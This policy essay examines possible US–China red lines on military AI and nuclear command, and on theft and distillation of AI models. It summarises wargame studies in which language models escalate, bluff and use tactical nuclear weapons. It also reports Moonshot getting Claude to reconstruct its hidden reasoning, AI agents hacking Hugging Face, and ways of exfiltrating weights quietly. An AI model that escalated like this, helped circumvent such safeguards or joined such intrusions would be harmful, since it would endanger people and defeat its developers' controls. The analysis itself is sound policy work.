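In nuclear command systems (NC3), AI could analyse warnings of an attack, help plan one, or carry messages. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov overruled a satellite system's report of American missile launches, correctly judging it a false alarm. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times.

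Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on narrower red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. In the Sisson collection, Sun points out that some missiles and bombers serve both nuclear and conventional missions. An AI system that detects such a missile being readied may be unable to determine whether the attack will be nuclear or conventional.

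Engineers describe a person as "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" if it acts unless a supervisor stops it, and "out of the loop" if it needs neither approval nor supervision. Sun would permit only the first two arrangements for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations, but would let some surveillance and supply systems run with less oversight. On-the-loop supervision would be a poor safeguard for a nuclear launch, because the machine would fire if the supervisor failed to act, though Sun may have had other nuclear command tasks in mind.

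### Lima and Shenzhen, clause by clause

At their Lima meeting, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. Beijing had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

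The Shenzhen understanding is known mainly from one interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes three versions he gave. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the last would cover only the start of a campaign and not the choices the drone made after that.

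VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, includes Xi's call for human control of AI but no mention of military decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Xi had used almost the same phrase in September about AI development in general. The phrase is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

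Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told NBC on the day of the meeting that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Trump's account supports Bessent's claim that limits came up, but not his claim that the leaders agreed on a military one.

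| Clause | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, as Bessent describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | A White House statement, echoed in China's summary | A television interview, with no written text |
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | All |
| Decision covered | Whether to use them | Any military decision, any major action, or the launch of a major operation |
| What humans must do | Keep "control" | Be "involved" |
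| Terms defined | None | None |
| Response to a breach | None stated | None stated |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the one decision in the Lima statement, but its standard is weaker. A person who controls a decision, as the Lima statement calls for, can refuse, whereas someone could be "involved" merely by reading the plan or by pressing a button when a screen turns green.

The word "decision" in the Lima statement doesn't cover the information and advice behind a president's choice. A president who approved a response recommended by an AI system, based on that system's warning that missiles would arrive in ten minutes, would still satisfy the statement. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. If Washington still holds to that policy,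 it could offer Beijing a stronger version of the Lima statement without changing how its forces work.

Congress is considering a legal limit close to Lima's. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted in June would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed that ban in a separate bill. Sun proposes extending Lima to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk.

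The Shenzhen understanding needs more basic work. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has publicly explained how it would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance. "Major" could refer to the number of troops, the likely deaths, the importance of the target or the danger of retaliation. These criteria can conflict. For example, a single missile fired at a Chinese early-warning radar would involve few people and perhaps kill nobody, yet Beijing might take it as the start of a nuclear strike.

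### What counts as human control

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. "Appropriate" could mean close supervision in a crowded city and very little against missiles over open sea, but the Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

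The Senate committee's draft is more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. Those records would help American investigators reconstruct an accident, and Washington could show some of them to Beijing.

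Many campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", a term that the British group Article 36 introduced into debates on autonomous weapons in 2013. In most versions, a person must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge a particular attack, and must be able to stop it. Governments have not agreed how much knowledge is enough, or whether one judgment may cover many attacks.

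China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, it gave five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

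Analysts generally read the list as banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. An autonomous drone would not be banned if its operators could recall it, or if it attacked only tanks. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it would endanger their own troops. China's paper also calls highly autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time.

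In practice, the American and Chinese positions are closer than their wording suggests. Both would allow a supervised drone to pick its own targets, and neither accepts the stricter definition of "meaningful human control". The two governments could probably agree quickly on a sentence about human control, but it might not stop either of them from building anything it wants.

### What the two militaries are building

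The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV, a new chapter describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, whereas today a human starts it. The doctrine also says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Its warnings include one against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

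A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. But a government that expects to need completely autonomous systems will be careful about promising China never to use them.

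The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline for the update. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fully autonomous weapon could meet that requirement if the right officer had authorised its use, even if that left no room for human judgment about each attack.

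The administration has already rejected a stricter limit at home. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. Hegseth then tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The administration is therefore unlikely to readily accept the same limit in an agreement with China.

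On 30 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He wants large numbers of cheap drones to fight alongside expensive weapons, and said the military would test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Under a memo dated 30 November, the command is to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

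The command is still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Trump could create it under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and Congress might have to grant the special budget powers Hegseth wants. The command is meant to buy, adapt and supply unmanned systems quickly. Creating it would not change the rules on human judgment, but it would field many more weapons that their makers and commanders want to work when communications fail.

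China has published less about its plans. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, had told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. Shen's position leaves China free to build highly autonomous weapons, as the 2022 working paper indicates.

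### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how AI models might behave in real ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began in peacetime, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

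All five models escalated, often at moments that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm was the most violent, which suggests a developer's choices affect how a model behaves in such games. Companies have since replaced all five models several times, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

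*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, put 214 national security experts through a fictional US–China crisis and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what its simulated teams did. A commander who used such a model to predict how a cautious or reckless opponent would behave could therefore be misled.

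Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, so it could bluff.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model conceded or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

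The 95% figure does not predict what would happen in a real crisis. The models played fictional leaders with complete authority, which no government proposes to give AI and the Lima statement rules out. They may also have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nobody would die. Payne's 21 games involved only three models, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

A command post would more likely use a model to summarise reports or draft options, with an officer choosing among them. Payne's results are a reason for caution even in this role. If a model rarely proposes backing down, the officer may get a list of options that doesn't include it. The effect of deadlines is also worrying, because officers are likely to rely on a model most when time is short. A more informative experiment would, like the biology trials, randomly assign officers to handle the same crisis with or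 without a model's advice. Researchers could then measure how much the advice changed the officers' orders.

### A thousand approvals in an hour

Suppose an AI system lists 1,000 targets on the first day of a war, and one officer approves them all in an hour, spending an average of 3.6 seconds on each. If the system is right 95% of the time, about 50 of the targets are mistakes, and the officer has little chance of finding them.

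The officer is "involved", so the strikes would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent describes it. They might also fall outside the American rules on autonomous weapons, since a person selected each target. But they would fail any serious test of meaningful human control, because the officer formally approves them with little real opportunity to intervene. Sun objects to this kind of arrangement.

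Reviewing about 1,000 targets for two minutes each would take one officer about 33 hours, or ten officers a little over three. A military can keep real control over a large number of strikes if it assigns enough people. It could also test the review by adding targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officers reject. If they approve nearly all of these, the review is not catching mistakes.

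A mistaken strike on a command post that also serves nuclear forces carries a far greater risk of escalation than one on an empty warehouse. The two governments could promise that a senior commander would decide separately on any target connected with nuclear forces or national leadership. Neither could check whether the other kept the promise, but each would have a strong reason of its own to keep it, because a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation.

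### A swarm that loses its link

If Chinese jamming cut off American drones patrolling near Taiwan from their operators, the drones could fly home, circle until the link returned, attack targets that a person had already approved, or start choosing targets themselves.

The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 addressed part of this problem. If an unmanned aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons lost contact, it was not to attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. Fully autonomous weapons came under different rules. An enemy needs only a jammer to defeat a swarm that always goes home when it loses contact, so both militaries have a motive to increase autonomy when nobody can supervise it.

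If the swarm attacks, a Chinese commander will see explosions but have no way of knowing whether an American ordered them. Bessent's narrowest version would permit the attack as long as a human launched the patrol. China's definition wouldn't forbid it either, because drones that attack only warships are not indiscriminate, even if nobody can recall them.

Kahl has suggested that both countries require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when fighters intercept an aircraft or ships shadow one another. A drone that lost contact would have to hold its fire. In peacetime, that would mean one interrupted patrol, which is worth accepting to avoid an accidental battle.

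During a war, neither side would agree to a rule that let the other disarm its drones by jamming them. Each might accept limits on what its drones can do without a human operator, such as attacking only types of target that a person has approved, inside a fixed area and before a fixed time. If Washington wanted to prevent drones from spreading the war to the Chinese mainland on their own, the area would need to exclude the mainland.

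### Missile defence that must fire in seconds

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. If a ship's radar detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has half a minute to identify it and shoot it down. If a dozen arrive together, the crew doesn't have time to approve each shot.

A rule requiring a person to approve every use of force would leave ships defenceless, so neither navy would accept it. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires extra senior review for most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. These systems also carry less risk of escalation than most, because they destroy incoming weapons rather than the ships or bases that fired them.

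Automated air defenses can still kill the wrong people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's human crew had about a minute to stop the engagement but did not. Near Taiwan, where airliners fly close to military aircraft, a similar mistake could kill hundreds of Chinese civilians.

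For these defences, the important human decision comes before an attack, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic fire. The commander can restrict it to objects above a certain speed and to one part of the sky, and turn it off when the danger passes. A US–China rule could require a person to make those choices and ban automatic fire at the ship or base that launched the missile. The crew has time to decide whether to strike the launcher, because it will usually still be within reach a few minutes later.

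## Theft of AI models

The United States and China are further apart on model theft than on military escalation. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, while most Chinese companies publish theirs, so the United States has more to lose from theft. American officials also call it theft when Chinese companies covertly train their models on large numbers of answers from American models. Chinese officials defend the technique as a standard way to develop AI.

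### Four ways to take a model

A hacker who breaks into a company's servers and copies the weights gets the whole model and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The copying may leave traces because the file is very large. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes if each parameter fills one byte. Sending that out at 10 megabytes a second would take about three and a half days, which would give an alert security team time to notice. But a thief could send it more slowly and hide it in ordinary traffic.

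An employee could also steal the weights. Insiders have permission to open the files, so there may be no sign of a break-in, but access records can narrow down the suspects. Investigators may still struggle to show whether a foreign government recruited the person.

A third target is training secrets, the methods a company has developed for building its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole methods two years ahead of its own would need an eighth as much computing power to get the same result, though it would still have to train the model. An employee can give away a secret in a conversation or a conference talk, often without leaving a trace.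 In 2024, however, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. This doesn't require access to the strong model's weights. The weaker model picks up only selected skills, and its developer still needs advanced chips. The company that runs the stronger model can see the requests but usually can't see how the answers are used.

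| Act | What the taker gains | Likely traces | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights by intrusion | The whole model, ready to run | Signs of a break-in and a very large transfer | Plainly illegal |
| An insider carrying weights out | The whole model, ready to run | Access records | Plainly illegal |
| Taking training secrets | Cheaper ways to build strong models | Often none | Illegal if they are trade secrets, but the boundary with an employee's general skills can be unclear |
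| Distillation through an ordinary account | Selected abilities | The company's records of requests | Generally legal, but a breach of contract if the terms forbid it |
| Distillation through disguised accounts | Selected abilities | Linked accounts, shared payments and repetitive requests | Fraud is illegal; whether the training itself is theft is disputed |

Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal and is common around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a developer who ignores those terms may be breaking a contract. The methods used to disguise distillation are often more clearly illegal. Anthropic describes networks of fake accounts that rely on stolen credit cards and API keys (the codes that customers' software uses to access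 a model), and using a stolen card is a crime regardless of what the account is used for.

It is less clear whether a model's answers are its maker's intellectual property. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for allegedly training on their work illegally. These lawsuits partly support Beijing's complaint of double standards, though they don't excuse the use of stolen cards.

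### How well laboratories are protected

In 2024 a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack.

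Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar scale to training secrets and identify 44 methods. They think most leading developers might already be taking the measures in the lower levels. Some companies might need government help to reach the top two levels, which could require isolated buildings, background checks to government standards and limits on researchers' travel.

The study does not grade any company. Developers may guard model weights better than their secret methods, since they can keep weights on a few central servers, while methods are spread across laptops, documents and people's memories. But if most developers have only the lower levels of protection, a determined intelligence service could probably steal at least their methods.

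Attackers are also getting better tools. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. RAND's levels sort attackers partly by skill and resources, so a laboratory that was safe from criminals in 2024 may no longer be safe from criminals with AI agents.

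### The accusations of 2026

In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in a memo eleven days earlier, as TechInformed noted. The numbers grew during the year. In September Anthropic published these figures for five companies:

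| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

They total about 190 million. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group of accounts.

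The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, because it is good training material. Anthropic hides the full reasoning and sends users a coded reference to it. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

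The US government took up the companies' complaints. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to WYSU (2026). In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from architectural changes.

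On 22 July, Bessent wrote that if Chinese companies' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). Companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, can lose access to American chips, software and cloud services.

On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said the accusations "lack factual basis and legal justification" and called them "typical acts of AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry argued that Washington was ignoring Chinese companies' own progress and the fact that the two countries' leading models had been released close together. It also threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism',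 threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this means awareness, not direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

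### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic has records of the requests and says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched information about Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff there. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. It has published conclusions and examples, but not the full records outsiders would need to check them.

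The charge about Fable 5 is less certain. The September advisory repeated it, but Anthropic's own report that month says most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, an older line of models. The report's main account of an attempt to copy Fable is about Zhipu, which gave up on copying the model's cyber abilities because of its safeguards. The US government may have other, unpublished evidence.

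The number of exchanges is also a weak measure of how much a company gained, since a small, well-chosen set of answers can be useful and millions of poor ones might add little. In a 2024 paper described by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University improved a model using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

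Better evidence came in November, after American companies had strengthened their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had fallen behind schedule partly because of these defences. The defences had also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google and Meta models instead. Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Distillation seems to have saved these companies time, but they could still make progress with less distillation.

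Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the crackdown to affect updates to existing models first, because developers use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training. Chan told VOA that limits on computing power would do more to delay the next generation (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

### Who would want this line

A ban on stealing model weights would protect the country with the stronger secret models, currently the United States. China would be giving up a possible shortcut, so it would need a reason to agree.

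China may soon have a reason to support a red line on model theft. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. Chinese laboratories would then have valuable secret weights of their own, which American spies would have more reason to steal.

Both governments would also lose if criminals got hold of a powerful model's stolen weights, whichever country the model came from. A gang could use the model to attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

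The two countries also share an interest in preventing sabotage. An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to delete them, damage the training data or insert a hidden flaw. A government that found an intruder might not know whether to expect theft or sabotage, just as it might not know the aim of an intruder in a power company. If both sides promised not to sabotage each other's laboratories, China would get something in return for a ban on theft. The promise would also protect the United States, whose laboratories have more to lose.

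American defences against distillation complicate this trade. The September advisory suggests that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company that does this is changing only its own product, but a Chinese developer that trained its next model on the altered answers might call it sabotage. Some innocent customers would also receive worse answers. An agreement would need to state that it covers breaking into a laboratory and not how a company responds to requests.

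### The 2015 pledge

The nearest precedent is an agreement made during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. Obama said beforehand that the United States was prepared to act if Chinese hacking of companies continued, and officials were considering sanctions. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two countries agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage.

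The agreement also included promises to respond promptly to requests about malicious cyber activity and to cooperate in investigations (Akin Gump, *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*). Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* also lists a high-level dialogue and work on international norms. None of these provisions specified a penalty for breaking the pledge, though the threat of sanctions remained. Standing next to Xi, Obama asked, "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times (2015)).

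The pledge appeared to work for a while. The American security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions it attributed to Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain all of it.

FireEye's count may have fallen for several other reasons. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and the later threat of sanctions may have added to the pressure. Xi was also reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption, which could have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Or Chinese hackers may have become more selective and harder to catch, in which case the true number of intrusions fell by less than FireEye's count.

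In December 2018 the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers. American officials said that China had broken the pledge, which Beijing denied. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so V in the earlier inequality (the value of keeping the arrangement) had probably fallen, leaving China with less to lose by breaking it.

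Sceptics see the pledge as a warning. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls it "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. Supporters of agreements can reply that a few years with less theft were worthwhile, and that pressure on Beijing seemed to work. The timing fits the view that pressure mattered more than the promise. A red line on model theft would therefore be more likely to hold if Washington could name a penalty and was willing to impose it.

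The 2015 wording would only partly cover AI models. Weights are valuable business information, so the pledge would forbid a Chinese agency from hacking Anthropic to help Alibaba. But it would not forbid the Chinese military from stealing the same weights for its own use, because the purpose would not be commercial. It also would not apply to an employee who carried the weights out on a hard drive, since that theft would not be "cyber-enabled".

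### Three versions of the line

*No state theft of weights.* The two governments could promise not to take the weights of each other's unreleased models by hacking or through insiders, whatever the purpose. This would fill both gaps in the 2015 pledge, and investigators would not have to prove a motive.

Whichever side was behind would be strongly tempted to cheat. In the earlier example, a government caught cheating loses 40. If stolen weights are worth 30 to it, the chance of being caught and correctly blamed must exceed 75% to deter it. Few laboratories could guarantee those odds against a skilled intelligence service. However, the stolen weights lose value as newer models overtake them.

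*No transfer of stolen weights.* Each government would promise never to give or sell stolen weights to companies, allies or armed groups. A government would gain little by breaking this promise, because passing the weights on would give away its advantage. It could also make the promise without admitting to any theft. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers similarly agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, although they keep their own.

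Intelligence agencies can be robbed too, so this promise should include keeping any stolen copy secure. The other side could not inspect the storage and might not learn of a failure until the weights appeared elsewhere. The definition should also cover altered copies. Otherwise a government could retrain a stolen model slightly and claim it was new.

As a confidence-building measure, the United States and China could warn each other when an AI model's weights are stolen. The company would report the theft to its own government, which would warn the other. The warning could describe what the model can do and how to recognise it, without explaining how the thief got in. Banks and hospitals in both countries could then prepare.

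Governments would have reasons to delay warning each other. A warning reveals a weakness, and news of it might prompt other criminals to look for the stolen weights. As with biological misuse, a warning could also tip off a government under suspicion, so the duty to warn could cover only cases where the evidence points to criminals or the weights are already circulating. Even then, the system would work only if companies noticed that their models had been stolen.

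### Distillation by a private firm

If a Chinese company used fake accounts to distil Claude without government orders, a ban on state theft of weights would not cover it, because the company is private and took no weights. The 2015 phrase "knowingly support" would not clearly cover it either, because the American agencies allege only that Beijing probably knew, which is not the same as supporting it.

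Beijing's policies make the distinction harder to apply. In January eight Chinese government agencies published a plan that encourages distillation for industrial use. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in the documents it reviewed. MacCarthy says the Chinese authorities implicitly tolerate researchers using American models through overseas resellers. An American official could call this state support, and a Chinese official could reply that distillation is a normal technique and that the government doesn't run these companies.

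At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported that Chinese companies have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects distillation to come up only in later rounds of the AI dialogue, once the two sides have built some trust.

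A red line would make more sense if it left out distillation and started with the fraud, because neither side would then have to settle whether a model's answers are intellectual property. Washington could send Beijing evidence of stolen credit cards and API keys and ask it to investigate, as the 2015 agreement provided for other cybercrimes.

Beijing has its own reason to cooperate. Anthropic found that the requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude included one from a user it believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analysing surveillance footage from Chengdu. An engineer at a major state-owned company also revealed internal code and working passwords. Both thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company.

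Without an agreement, the United States could still punish distillation with sanctions, but Uren (2026) doubts in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the administration would risk damaging relations with China. In June, the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Uren also expects the resellers to survive most restrictions, because students, programmers and hobbyists pay for their services too. Some resellers sell records of these customers' conversations to AI companies, which can then distil a model without querying it themselves.

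Blocking distillation could make other kinds of theft more attractive. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April that the methods for taking American AI tend to escalate, and that the most extreme would involve substantial help from China's security services. A company that can no longer collect Claude's answers might instead pay an Anthropic employee for the model's weights. Laboratories therefore need to protect their weights better as they get better at stopping distillation.

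### Stolen weights published anonymously

Suppose someone anonymously posts the weights of a restricted American model on a file-sharing site, and thousands of people download them within hours.

The publication looks like a breach of the promise not to pass on stolen weights, but nobody knows who is responsible. A Chinese agency might have leaked the file, a criminal gang might have released it after the company refused to pay a ransom, or an employee might have released it because they believed everyone should have the model. If the United States punished China on suspicion alone, it could punish the wrong party.

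If the company stored slightly different copies of the model in different places, investigators could tell from the published file which copy had leaked. They would still need access records or other evidence to find out who took it and connect the theft to a government.

The US and Chinese governments could agree in advance on how to respond if a stolen model is posted online and the thief has not yet been identified. Each would warn operators of critical infrastructure, share evidence about where the file first appeared, and ask websites in its country to remove it. These steps would slow the file's spread but not stop it.

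Governments would also have to decide whether their own companies could use the leaked model. A Chinese developer could study it to improve its own products without having stolen anything. A ban would be hard to enforce once the file was widely available, but regulators could at least stop companies from openly selling services based on it. If Beijing refused to impose that limit, American officials would probably suspect it of having wanted the leak.

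### Spying on a laboratory to judge its safety

Suppose Chinese intelligence hears that an American laboratory has built a model that can break into almost any network. An agent gets into the laboratory's computers and copies the model's safety test results but not its weights.

In 2015 Obama distinguished between spying on a rival government, which he acknowledged the United States did, and stealing companies' intellectual property (Fortune, 2015). Spying on an AI laboratory's safety tests doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the target is a company but the spy wants to know about a danger to China. The information might even calm Beijing if the tests showed that the model was weaker than rumoured.

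A rule based on purpose would permit this spying, but anyone caught copying weights could claim to be testing the model's safety. Kimmel's criticism of the 2015 pledge also applies, since each government would have to accept the other's word about its intent.

A rule based on what the intruder takes would be easier to enforce than one based on the intruder's purpose. Copying a model's weights would be a breach even if the intruder only wanted to test them, while reading a safety report would remain ordinary espionage, which the laboratory could try to stop and the government could protest. The difference in size would help investigators tell the two apart, because a safety report might be a few megabytes and a three-terabyte model is about a million times larger.

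A safety report can contain training secrets. For example, a description of how a model learned to find software flaws might help a rival build a similar one. But a promise not to take such secrets would be almost impossible to check, because they spread so easily through conversations and job changes. The red line would therefore work better if it covered only model weights.

An intruder discovered near the weights could also set off a crisis before copying anything, because the laboratory's security team could not rule out theft or sabotage. Each government could reduce the other's need to spy by voluntarily sharing some test results, though the other might not believe the results.

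## Use by non-state actors and third parties

Most of the red lines discussed so far would limit what a government's own hackers, soldiers and spies may do. A red line on use by third parties and non-state actors, the last item on Triolo's list, would commit each government to preventing harm by people it does not command, as would a pledge on biological misuse. A government can't order a ransomware gang to stop, and may not know the gang exists.

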